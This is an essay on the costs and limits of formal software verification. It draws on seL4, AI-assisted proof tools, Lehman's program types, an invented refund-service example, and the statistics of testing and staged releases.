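The abstract specification of seL4 took about four months of work, and the proofs specific to seL4 took about 33 times as much. By this measure, companies can afford specifications but not proofs, though the four months probably understate the work of specifying, because a good part of getting the specification right happened during the proof. While proving that the detailed specification matched the abstract one, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract one, and about half of all the changes at this stage related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. The team was also designing the kernel itself, so it could settle any question about what the kernel should do.

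Of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, seven said that requirements are difficult to express formally, and four said that the amount of specification to write can be overwhelming. Five struggled to write specifications that were strong enough to be worth proving but weak enough for the proof to be feasible. It is easy to see that "the output is ordered" is too weak a postcondition for `sort`, but spotting a similar weakness in a less familiar program takes some experience. One interviewee called transcribing the user's intent "the bottleneck". Brugger and colleagues were surprised that specification, rather than proof, was the limiting step in some projects.

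Proof was nonetheless the larger expense at seL4. Klein and colleagues put the total cost at $362 per line of code. They estimated that repeating the work for a new kernel with the existing tools would take 8 person-years, or $127 per line. That is about twice what a standard estimation tool predicts for a conventionally engineered kernel of the same size, but far below the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high-level security certification. (The team's 2009 paper gave the certification figure as $10,000, which Klein and colleagues correct as a typo.) A company that must already pay for certification might therefore find verification inexpensive by comparison, while one that sells ordinary software would see its costs roughly double.

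A member of the seL4 team wrote in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on his blog microkerneldude, that verification effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. By that rule, a program ten times as large as seL4 would take about a hundred times the effort. This is a strong reason to verify one small component and leave the rest of the product to testing, as Brugger and colleagues also recommend.

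A proof is valid for only one version of the code, so every change brings more work, and how much depends on the change. If an engineer makes a sorting routine faster, the specification stays the same and only the proof needs repair. If customers want the routine to sort "de Vries" under V, someone has to change the specification first, then the code and the proof.

Small optimisations to the seL4 kernel that took about a day to program took one person two or three days to verify. Redesigning the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, took nine person-months of proof work. The size of a code change is a poor predictor of the proof effort. Adding a new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year because the new feature broke assumptions that proofs elsewhere relied on. Klein and Kolanski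 (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, say that change is painful in normal software and more so in high-assurance software.

Of the 29 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, twelve raised proof maintenance. Eight complained about unstable proofs, where a slight change to one definition makes apparently random proofs fail. The interviewees broadly concluded that teams should verify "frozen" code. Yet they also recommended starting verification early, when it can still influence the design but the code is changing the most. Brugger and colleagues point out this conflict and know of no mature solution. A company that releases new versions every week would effectively never verify its code if it waited for the code to be frozen.

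The last cost is expert staff. Nineteen of the 29 said that verification demands a lot of expertise, and twelve described a steep learning curve. Several thought that it requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming, so a good programmer doesn't necessarily make a good verification engineer. Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like those for seL4. A company that hires one of them then depends on that person to repair the proofs.

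The colleagues of these specialists also have to learn something about verification. Fifteen interviewees found it hard to communicate with people outside the field. One said that engineering teams refused to accept automatically generated code into their repository because "No human would write this." The aerospace survey likewise distinguishes between experts, ordinary users and decision makers, who need only a general idea of what formal analysis can do.

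### A break-even calculation

A company can compare these costs with the losses that a specification and proof would prevent. The investment pays if:

> total cost < years in use × serious faults per year × share of faults prevented × loss per fault

"Faults" here means those that testing and review would miss, since the others would be caught without verification. The share prevented is below 100% because a specification can omit something that matters and some faults lie outside the verified code.

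The table applies this to three components over five years. All the numbers are invented. The payment kernel is a small piece of code that moves money between accounts. Its specification requires, for instance, that no payment goes through twice and that no transfer creates or destroys money. The price calculator works out discounts for an online shop. The internal dashboard shows a company's managers sales by region.

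| Invented figures, in euros | Payment kernel | Price calculator | Internal dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 60,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Proving the code | 240,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Updating the specification | 30,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Repairing the proofs | 120,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Training | 50,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| **Total cost over five years** | **500,000** | **230,000** | **205,000** |
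| Serious faults per year | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Share prevented | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Loss per fault | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 500 |
| **Loss avoided over five years** | **1,400,000** | **100,000** | **7,500** |

The payment kernel passes easily, although it has only one serious fault every five years and costs the most of the three to verify. The dashboard has thirty times as many faults but fails by a wide margin, because when it shows a wrong figure, a manager notices and a developer fixes it in a few hours. A fault in the payment kernel costs 4,000 times as much as one in the dashboard, and no plausible difference in the cost of verification could make up for that. This is why so many of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees named criticality.

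The result for the payment kernel is uncertain because nobody knows the fault rate in advance. If it were one serious fault in twenty years, the avoided loss would fall to €350,000 and the project would no longer pay. The decision also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose customers absorb four fifths of it and the company only €400,000 per fault. At the original fault rate, the company then avoids a loss of €280,000 by spending €500,000, so it declines, even though it and its customers together would have gained €900,000. This is the externality that Kleppmann describes. Liability rules or a demanding customer could correct it, and four responses in the aerospace survey suggested requiring formal methods in new contracts.

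### Which of these costs AI lowers

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering "in the foreseeable future". He wrote that language models were getting good at writing proof scripts, and that although a specialist still had to guide them, he could imagine full automation within a few years. Writing proofs is an unusually suitable task for a model that makes things up, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He also expects demand for verification to grow, because a proof could replace human review of AI-written code.

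In 2026 the work needed for proofs fell sharply, at least for experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in operating-systems courses. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4. The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework, and AI agents did much of the writing. Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, this is less than one person-year, compared with about 20 for seL4's proofs and tools.

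The two proofs establish different things. The xv6 proof covers boot code and several processor cores running at once, which the original seL4 proof did not. But it doesn't show that one process can't leak data to another, which the seL4 team later proved for its own kernel. The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of the kernel, ten times the ratio for seL4. A proof that long would have been far too expensive for people to write or read, but only the proof checker has to go through it.

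Other results from 2026 point in the same direction:

- *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that automatically proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.
- *ProofCoder* (2026) reports raising the success rate on program-verification proofs from 47% to 60% in its best configuration, at about half the computing cost of the previous best system.
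- Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes agents that wrote and verified security software at secunet, a German security company. For one encryption scheme, he spent about six hours supervising, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work.

Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in supervision, but he bases this on a single comparison that he calls "illustrative only". For the scheme in that comparison, the agents proved only the absence of run-time errors, so the estimate doesn't include the work of writing a functional specification.

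Large programs remain harder than these figures suggest. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software repositories, GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the specifications it received when it wrote both the code and the proofs, but finishing an entire repository was much harder. Part of the reason is that a finished repository must meet every specification. If a repository had 20 specifications and the model had an independent 87.3% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them about 7% of the time. In practice, the specifications within a repository depend on each other, and in the successful runs the model built libraries of shared intermediate results.

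Proof repair should get cheaper for the same reasons as proof. The consultancy Tweag (2026) counts maintenance among the biggest costs of formal proofs, because a small change to a data type can affect many of them, and language models are useful for edits scattered across many files. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes repairing his seven-year-old proof of some code for copying memory. The code was still correct, but the proof no longer went through with the latest version of the prover. He expected the repair to take several days, but an agent did it in about an hour with a few hints. Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the prover, and he chose a case with detailed annotations already in place, so this is closer to a product demonstration than to a measurement. *VerusWeave* (2026) is a more independent test, a benchmark in which agents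 repair proofs of concurrent programs without changing the code or the specification.

That restriction also limits how much proof repair can help a company. An agent can fix a proof after an optimisation without asking anybody, but when the desired behaviour changes, somebody still has to decide on the new specification.

Training costs are likely to fall too, though by less. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can replace specialised proof-writing systems and get better results, so a company may need fewer people who can write proofs by hand. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to set out the overall plan in substantial detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. A company without similar expertise would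 presumably have taken longer or failed.

Kleppmann concedes that once proof is automatic, the challenge moves to defining the specification correctly, and that reading and writing specifications still takes expertise and careful thought. He counts this as progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and the seL4 figures support that claim. *Pre-QED* (2026) likewise argues that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) holds that the AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and concludes that reviewing and testing specifications now matters more than ever.

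AI can help find difficult proofs when the statement to prove already exists. In November 2026, a researcher at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's checker accepted it. Mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis says long before anyone could prove it. In the New York Times, Metz describes start-ups such as &Truth and Axiom that hope to apply the same proof techniques to software, in hours or days instead of years. Metz adds that somebody must first write formal specifications of how an application should behave.

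AI can help write specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) puts the API cost of its specification-writing agent at about $0.62, and contrasts this with a project where people spent five months specifying and verifying a parser for security certificates. Its cost analysis includes computing time and fees, but not the time a person would need to judge whether the specifications are the right ones.

In the invented example, suppose AI cuts the cost of proving and of repairing proofs by 90% and leaves the other costs unchanged. Verifying the price calculator then costs €90,500, which makes it barely worthwhile. Companies would start to verify components like this, which is the kind of change Kleppmann expects. Verifying the payment kernel becomes an even better investment, at €176,000, but writing and updating the specification now makes up about half of that cost, up from less than a fifth. The dashboard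 is still not worth verifying. Even if proof and training were free, its specification would cost €70,000 over five years, to avoid losses of €7,500.

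## Can the wanted behaviour of ordinary software be written down in advance?

The break-even calculation assumed that somebody knew what each component should do and only had to decide whether to pay for writing it down. A rival explanation for the missing specifications is that nobody has settled what ordinary software should do. People find out what they want from a program by using it, and cheaper tools can't help them write down a decision they haven't made. The practitioners who told Brugger and colleagues that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements were describing a similar problem.

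### Lehman's three kinds of program

The best-known version of this explanation is in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980), which divides programs into three types by how they relate to the problem they solve.

A specification completely defines the problem that an S-type program solves. Lehman's examples include finding the lowest common multiple of two integers and placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another (collected in Expressions of Change, *Lehman's SPE-classfication*, 2017). Sorting numbers is another such problem. In *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, Lehman and Ramil compare the specification to a contract with the program's users. Once the users have accepted the specification and the program satisfies it, the supplier has done the job. If the users then dislike the results, they need a new specification and, by definition,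 a new program.

A P-type program approximates a solution, as in Lehman's example of chess. The rules are exact, and so is the definition of the best move. It is the move that does best against perfect play, found by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer can search that many continuations, so a chess program must take shortcuts, and its makers judge it by how well it plays. They could still prove that it makes only legal moves.

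An E-type program mechanises a human or social activity, such as stock control, share trading or the administration of a business. Expressions of Change gives three reasons why such programs keep changing. First, the original statement of the problem rests on opinion and judgement, and using the program shows where these were wrong. Second, the program changes the habits and expectations of the people around it. If a shop makes returns easy with an online form, customers may start ordering three sizes and sending two back, and the shop will then want a limit it didn't need before. Third, the world changes independently of the program.

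Proof matters less for E-type programs. Lehman wrote that such a program may be "formally correct but useless", or may violate its specification and still satisfy its users (quoted in a 2020 blog summary of his paper *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*).

Lehman had better evidence that software changes than of why it changes. He reported that about 70% of US spending on programs in 1977 went on maintenance. But he counted bug repairs as maintenance, along with adaptations and extensions, so the figure doesn't show how much was spent on meeting new requirements. In *Software Evolution* (2003), Lehman and Ramil concede that a shortage of data limits statistical analysis of how software evolves.

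Requirements can be written down even if they change constantly, though the changes make the specification more expensive to maintain. If a shop's return period is 30 days today and 60 days next year, somebody can still write down the 30-day rule today. The real difficulty is that people form some wishes only after using the program, so nobody can write those down in advance.

Lehman himself claimed that an E-type system can always be divided into smaller parts until every part is an S-type program, and so can be specified. The verified components in industry fit this description quite well. Operating systems are on the list of E-type programs, for example, yet the seL4 microkernel, the core of one, has a functional specification. However, exact specifications of the parts don't settle what the whole system should do. A module can calculate a 15% restocking fee exactly as specified even if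 the fee drives customers away.

### Specifications that change during construction

Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, argue against the idea that a specification should be complete before coding starts. Their example is the controller of a package router, a machine that directs packages to their destinations, but two smaller examples show the reasoning.

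Implementing a specification can reveal reasons to change it. Consider a stack, a store of data from which a program always takes the most recently added item. A natural specification lets the program add an item at any time. But if the programmer keeps the stack in an array with room for 1,000 items, the next item doesn't fit. Because of this technological limit, the specification now needs a maximum size and a rule for what happens when the stack is full, and every piece of code that uses the stack has to handle the case where an item can't be added. In another example, a programmer building the search command of a text editor reuses an existing pattern-matching routine. The routine happens to support wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, so the programmer adds them to the specification. Nobody had asked for wild cards, but they are useful and take almost no extra work.

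These are good arguments against finishing the specification first, but in both cases an exact specification exists at the end, and a verifier needs one only when it runs. The seL4 team kept changing its abstract specification during the proof, much as Swartout and Balzer would have predicted, and still finished both the specification and the proof.

A team that is unsure what it wants could also build a rough version first and write the specification afterwards. Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that specifying first and prototyping first had each produced good software. They suggest that both work because the final implementation is the second time somebody thinks carefully about the problem. Rayside, Milicevic and colleagues, in *Agile Specifications*, likewise argue that formal methods and agile methods, in which teams build software in short steps and adjust it as they learn, differ more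 because of current technology than because of any deep disagreement. They propose an interpreter that runs a mixture of specification statements and ordinary code, so that a team could specify what it has settled and program the rest.

### Does verification only move the difficulty?

*The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits, 2026) describes a "specification inversion": to prove a system entirely correct, somebody must first write a flawless and comprehensive specification, so the need for absolute precision moves from the code to the specification. Livshits thinks that for a messy real-world application, this is often harder and slower than writing the application. He adds that programmers who write code by hand work out a mental specification as they go, and that specifications probably take more thought per line than code.

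Livshits gives no measurements for this. The abstract specification of seL4 is much shorter than the kernel's code, but a microkernel is not a messy application, so this doesn't refute him. A small piece of evidence in his favour comes from his own article, which shows how to test a sorting routine on thousands of random lists. The test checks only that the output is ordered, so a routine that returns the empty list would pass. Livshits may just have wanted a short illustration, but when half the specification of sorting is missing from an article about specifications, it is easy to believe that people will leave things out of a specification for payroll.

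Livshits's argument is weaker against partial specifications. It assumes that the goal is to prove the whole system correct, which few companies want. He recommends verifying selected parts and relying on types and tests for the rest. A company that cares mainly about not losing money can specify that and leave the layout of its invoices unspecified.

Leslie Lamport, the creator of TLA+, argues in *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (2015) that leaving out the specification doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding what a program should do. However vague the problem is, the program has to do something in every case that comes up. If nobody has decided in advance, the programmer decides while coding, perhaps without noticing. Lamport therefore thinks that vague requirements call for more thought before coding, and that people find out whether they have understood something by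 writing it down.

Lamport's example is a program that lays out TLA+ formulas on the page. He wanted it to align them the way the user intended, which nobody can state precisely. So he wrote six alignment rules and had the program report which ones it was applying. The rules needed a lot of debugging, but he found this much easier than debugging 850 lines of code. The program still gets some alignments wrong, and he accepts that no program can always do the right thing when the right thing is subjective.

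This is a better argument for writing specifications than for making them formal. The six rules were in careful prose, which no verifier could have used, and Lamport estimates that a couple of prose sentences are enough for 95% of code. He recommends formal specifications mainly for intricate algorithms and for systems where many things happen at once. Unlike most programmers, he was also writing a tool for his own language and could settle any question himself.

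Lamport is least convincing on clients who don't know what they want. Some programmers conclude that they should code quickly and let the client complain about the result. Lamport replies that comparing specifications with blueprints easily refutes this. But most people can make some sense of a floor plan, while very few can read TLA+, and rewriting a function takes less work than moving a wall. For many clients, a prototype is probably more useful than a formal specification.

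Others share Lamport's view that writing a specification is worthwhile for the mistakes it uncovers. Hoare (1996) calls the step from requirements to specification the most crucial stage of a project, where finding a single error or simplification justifies all the effort. In 12 of the 29 interviews that Brugger and colleagues analysed, practitioners described finding bugs in code or specifications as a success of verification.

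### The exact rules of a refund service

An invented example shows how much of an ordinary business program these arguments apply to. An online shop wants a service that decides on refunds and pays them. Its managers ask that the service never refund more than the customer paid, never refund the same item twice, get the money to the customer through the bank, and treat doubtful claims fairly.

The limit on the total is an invariant, and it fits on one line:

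> For every order, 0 ≤ `refunded` ≤ `paid`.

Here `paid` is what the shop received for the order and `refunded` is the total of all refunds the service has approved. Even with these definitions, someone has to decide whether a voucher counts as payment. If it does, a customer who bought a €30 shirt with €10 in cash and a €20 voucher can turn the voucher into cash by returning the shirt. The managers might decide to keep separate totals for cash and vouchers.

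The rule "never refund the same item twice" is less clear than it sounds. A customer may buy two identical mugs and find both broken. If "item" means a product in the catalogue, the rule blocks the second refund, so "item" has to mean an individual mug. That definition still causes a problem with partial refunds. Suppose a €30 shirt arrives with a button missing, and the shop refunds €10 and lets the customer keep it. A week later a seam splits and the customer sends the shirt back. The rule forbids refunding the remaining €20, which the managers never intended. A better rule is that the total refunded for each individual item must not exceed its price.

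The managers thought they had given two clear instructions, but writing them down raised questions about vouchers, mugs and partial refunds, as we would expect from Lamport's argument. A programmer who went straight to the code would have answered the same questions by choosing what to store in the database.

A precise rule can also reveal faults that are hard to see in the code. Suppose a customer and a shop employee both request a €40 refund on a €50 order at the same moment. Each request reads that `refunded` is 0, finds that €40 is within the limit, and goes ahead, so the service approves €80 in refunds. Either request would have been correct on its own. To prove that the rule always holds, a verifier has to account for every way the steps of the two requests can interleave, and the proof fails until the programmer makes the check and the update a single indivisible step. Lamport notes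 that tests are unlikely to catch errors that occur only occasionally.

Many business systems have similar rules about money, access and data loss. In the refund service, only the customer who placed the order or an authorised employee may request a refund, and a crash must not erase a refund that the service has approved. These rules are also fairly stable. The shop may change its return period every season, but it is unlikely to start wanting refunds to exceed payments. (It can record extra compensation for an angry customer as a different kind of payment.) A single E-type program can therefore contain many rules that stay the same for years, so Lehman's types seem to fit individual requirements better than whole programs.

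But a service that refuses every claim satisfies all of these rules, since `refunded` stays at 0. To exclude it, the managers need a rule that requires the service to pay, such as one that gives customers the full price back if they return an item unopened within 30 days. This still leaves many cases open. If a customer returns an opened item on day 20, the rules permit any refund from nothing to the full price. Lamport warns that a list of properties is usually a poor specification, because readers can't easily work out from it what the program should do in every situation.

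### What has to be true of the bank

The obligation to pay also depends on facts outside the program. "Unopened" describes a box, and the service knows only what a warehouse worker typed about the box. The bank causes a more serious problem:

1. The service approves a refund of €40 and asks the bank to pay it.
2. The bank pays.
3. A network fault destroys the bank's confirmation.
4. The service waits and receives no answer. It would see exactly the same thing if the bank had never received the request.

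If the service sends the request again, the customer may get €80, but if it never resends requests, a customer whose request was lost gets nothing. The invariant doesn't help choose between these, because `refunded` is €40 in either case. "Never refund more than was paid" could refer to the shop's records or to the money that leaves its account, and the proof so far covers only the records.

A proof about the money needs a model of the bank. A common remedy is to give every refund its own number and have the bank treat a repeated number as the same request. The programmer can then write down two assumptions about the environment, meaning everything outside the program that affects it:

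- For each number, the bank pays the requested amount at most once.
- If the service keeps asking, the bank eventually pays and confirms.

The first assumption is enough to prove that the shop never pays out too much. Every approved refund has one number, so the bank's payments for an order can't add up to more than `refunded`, and the invariant keeps `refunded` at or below `paid`. If we add the second assumption, and the service retries until it gets an answer, we can also prove that every approved refund is eventually paid exactly once.

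Both results depend on assumptions. If the bank forgets the numbers after 24 hours and the service repeats a request after a weekend breakdown, the customer gets the money twice. The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions is false. A prover cannot detect this, so somebody has to read the bank's documentation or ask the bank.

Ladkin discusses Smith's argument that this kind of gap rules out rigorous verification. Smith argues that programmers build a system on a model of the problem, and mathematics cannot show how that model relates to the real world. His premise is right, but his conclusion is too strong. A rigorous proof that the shop's money is safe if the bank behaves in two stated ways is still useful, and the shop can see from it which two things to ask the bank about.

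The answers can go out of date, though. Lehman and Ramil (in the earlier of their two papers) observe that software doesn't wear out like a machine, but often seems to deteriorate because outside changes have made its assumptions false. They describe maintenance as keeping those assumptions valid. Livshits points out that verified code has to work with unverified databases, caches and code for reading incoming data. The refund service makes many assumptions, including that its database carries out the indivisible step properly and that no cache (a store of recently used data) supplies an old value of `refunded`. The shop can compare its records with the bank's statement every night, but it would discover a false assumption this way only after losing some money.

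### Doubtful claims

The remaining goal is to treat doubtful claims fairly. Suppose a customer reports their third missing parcel in a year, but the courier recorded it as delivered. The customer may be lying, or thieves may be taking parcels from the hallway of their building.

A programmer could easily write an exact rule for this. The service might approve a claim automatically if it is for less than €50 and the customer has made fewer than two others in the past twelve months, and refuse it otherwise. A verifier could prove that the service follows the rule, but not that the rule is fair. The rule would wrongly refuse a third claim within a year from the honest customer in the building with the thieves. Dishonest customers will learn to claim €49, and the managers will want a different rule once they notice. Lehman and Ramil's later paper makes the general point that installing and using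 a system changes the activity it was built for.

A specification can cover some aspects of fairness. It could require that two claims with the same relevant facts get the same answer, but somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. If the customer's address counts, the service can make allowances for the building with the thieves, but it can also treat everyone in a poor neighbourhood as a suspect. The managers may disagree about which facts are relevant, and their customers may disagree with all of them.

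Shops without software let somebody judge such cases, and a specification can require the same. It can state that the service must send every doubtful claim to an employee and never refuse one by itself. Both requirements are exact and a verifier could check them, although they specify only who decides, not what a fair decision would be.

### If writing specifications cost nothing

If the shop could turn any decision its managers have made into a correct formal specification, instantly and for free, it would have no reason not to specify its rules on money, access and data loss. Even the internal dashboard, which was not worth specifying at €70,000, would get a rule that the regional totals must match the recorded sales. Changes would matter less too, because the shop could update the specification within minutes of each new decision. These specifications are therefore missing because of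 cost, and the claim that ordinary software has nothing settled to specify is wrong in these cases.

Even if writing a specification took no effort, the shop would still have to find out how the bank, the courier and the database behave, and notice when they change. It would also still have to decide about the vouchers. Writing the specification might raise such questions sooner, but the managers would still have to answer them. A coding agent can't infer the missing decisions from an ambiguous prompt either. Some questions have no answer yet, because people disagree about what is fair or because nobody will know what they want until they have used the service for a few months.

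The size of this remainder must vary a lot between programs. Lamport's 95% doesn't help us estimate it, because he was estimating how simple most code is, not how far people agree on what it should do. For the payment kernel in the break-even example, the remainder would be mostly assumptions about other systems. For a web page that recommends products, it would include nearly everything the shop cares about, because the shop wants recommendations that customers like and can only find out what they like by showing them some.

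## What do tests and user feedback establish without a specification?

A shop that builds the refund service without a formal specification still checks it before it handles real money. Its programmers write unit tests, which run one small piece of code on chosen inputs, and integration tests, which run several pieces together, for instance to see whether an approved refund reaches the bank's test system. In code review, a colleague reads each change. The shop then releases the new version to a small share of its customers, monitors errors and payments, and returns to the old version if something looks wrong. Customers find some of the remaining faults and report them.

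### How widely companies use these checks

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports in *Testing* that 87% of the developers it surveyed in 2020 had tests in their projects and 68% used unit tests. In the 2023 edition, 80% called testing integral to their projects, but only 58% of the people involved in testing developed automated tests. Much testing therefore probably still consists of people trying the program out.

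JetBrains' *The State of Software Quality Report 2024*, a survey of over 800 software professionals, found similar results. Of the respondents, 27% did not run automated checks on every proposed change, and 39% named manual testing as the quality practice that takes the most resources. Tricentis, which sells testing tools and so has an interest in reporting inadequate testing, surveyed more than 2,500 executives and developers for its 2026 report. Six in ten organisations reported deploying untested code, according to Digital IT News' *Tricentis 2026 Quality Transformation Report Released*, about the same as the 63% the year before.

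Large internet companies rely heavily on staged release. According to InfoQ (2017), Facebook first released a change that had passed the automated tests to its own employees. Any regression (something that used to work and no longer did) stopped the process. Otherwise, the change went to 2% of production and then, if monitoring found nothing unusual, to everyone. Facebook also collected user reports with a tool called Flytrap and kept many new features behind a switch, so engineers could turn off a faulty feature without going back to an old version.

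*Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the system Meta uses to release software to its servers, which manages over 30,000 deployment pipelines. Of the pipelines for services that run in containers, a standard way of packaging server software, 97% deploy without any manual step, and 55% put every change into production as soon as it passes the automated tests. Few companies automate deployment this much, but Meta's releases depend heavily on what passing a test establishes.

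### The oracle problem

Generating test inputs is easy compared with deciding whether the outputs are right, a task that Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) call the oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. A formal specification often solves this problem, because a computer can check any output against the postcondition. But they write that in most industrial testing, testers have no formal specification and must check the program's behaviour by hand.

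Researchers have put comparatively little work into helping testers who have no automatic oracle. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, of which 317 dealt with oracles based on specifications and only 56 with this problem.

Even a careful person may be unable to judge an output, because some programs exist to find an answer that nobody knows, such as next year's sales. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable". For most programs, though, testers can find a partial oracle, which recognises some wrong outputs. The table shows five partial oracles for the sorting routine.

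| Partial oracle | Check on the sorting routine | A wrong routine that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value written by hand | 3, 1, 2 must give 1, 2, 3 | One that always returns 1, 2, 3 |
| Crashes | The routine must finish without crashing | One that returns the empty list |
| Earlier version | The output must match last year's release | One that still has last year's bug |
| Second program | The output must match that of another team's routine | One that shares a mistake with the other team's |
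| Relation between outputs | Shuffling the input must not change the output | One that sorts in descending order |

These oracles are mostly sound but very incomplete. (Barr and colleagues use the two words the other way round.)

Expected values work well when somebody knows the right answer, but each new input needs a new judgement. That judgement may also be wrong, which is a problem for AI coding benchmarks too. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Daikon, a tool that watches a program run and guesses its invariants. When people sorted the guesses into correct and incorrect, they misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

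Crashes are the easiest test oracle to use. A fuzzing harness can try generated inputs for days, and engineers can sometimes use the same harness to prove a theorem about all inputs. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of the web applications had anomalies or execution failures. But checking for crashes won't reveal that a refund service pays every customer double, because the service can do that without crashing.

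An earlier version of a program is a good oracle as long as the programmer wants the behaviour to stay the same, for example after an optimisation. This is why AWS could compare its new authorization engine with the old one. But when the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, the old version gives the wrong answer for every return made from day 31 to day 60. Somebody then has to decide which differences between the versions the shop intended.

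Comparing two programs catches a mistake only if they don't both make it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, which failed on an average of 0.07% of a million test inputs. If two such versions failed independently, they would fail together on about one input in two million. According to the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, shared failures were far more common than independence predicts. They point out that hardware failures follow the laws of physics, whereas programming errors come from human reasoning. Two teams that read the same ambiguous sentence may well misread it in the same way.

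Metamorphic testing checks relations between outputs, so it works even when nobody knows the right output for any single input. For example, a routine that computes eˣ should return values for 0.3 and −0.3 that multiply to 1. A search for pages that mention cats or dogs should return at least as many results as a search for cats alone.

Testers can also combine relations. A routine that returns the empty list passes the shuffling test, but it fails if we also require that adding a number to the input makes the output one entry longer. The descending sort passes both tests. Each relation is a small piece of specification that testers usually have to think of themselves. Barr and colleagues consider finding these relations automatically the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing.

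### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the refund service passes every test. If it fails on a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is:

> (1 − p)ⁿ

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that software failures can be treated as random because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, even though a program doesn't wear out and its faults are there from the start.

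If n independent runs show no failure, the failure rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where the left side is the chance of seeing no failure in n runs. At any higher failure rate, that chance would be less than 5%. For example, 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%.

The rule assumes that the runs are a random sample of real use. A suite of 3,000 unit tests is not such a sample, because programmers pick the inputs. Their inputs may find more faults than random ones would, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the result. The rule also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the same clean record supports a failure rate below 0.2%.

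In principle, testing also has to start over after each bug fix, because the fixed program is a new program. One could instead extrapolate from how the failure rate has fallen so far. Butler and Finelli try this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix, 0.26% after three and 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the reliability they consider necessary for aircraft control, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

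Aircraft and railway systems often have targets near one dangerous failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting such a rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines running at once. Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 10 billion hours, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, for the stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight.

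Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". The safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level, yet recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

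Formal verification doesn't entirely escape this problem. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment could show whether verified software achieves such rates. The case for relying on a proof at these rates rests on its reasoning, including the specification and the assumptions about the hardware.

Ordinary business software can be tested faster than flight-control software. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it can hardly go faster than real life. The refund service receives separate requests, and a computer could replay a million of them overnight. But a person still has to check the answers. If an employee needs two minutes per refund, checking 3,000 of them takes 100 hours. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million would mean checking 3 million refunds, which would take 100,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work. A formal specification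 would let a computer do this checking.

### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release avoids some of this effort by letting users judge the outputs. How well it works depends mainly on how often a fault occurs.

Suppose a shop gives a new version to 10,000 users, who have one session each. A fault that strikes one session in 1,000 will hit about ten of them, and the chance of missing it completely is below 1 in 20,000. A fault that strikes one session in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all:

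> 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

If the shop sees no failures in the trial and releases the version to everyone, ten million sessions will produce about a hundred failures. The trial would need about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of revealing the fault at least once. Even then, the shop may overlook a single complaint among the usual ones.

The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Facebook's employees probably have newer phones than most of its users, and a two-day trial in the middle of the month won't run the code that closes the accounts at month-end. Adding more users won't expose a fault if none of them meets the conditions that trigger it.

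### Which faults users report

User feedback works best for faults that are visible, frequent and reversible. If the "request refund" button stops working, customers notice at once, many complain, and the shop restores the old version within the hour. Customers lose little time, and the shop doesn't need a specification to know that the button is broken.

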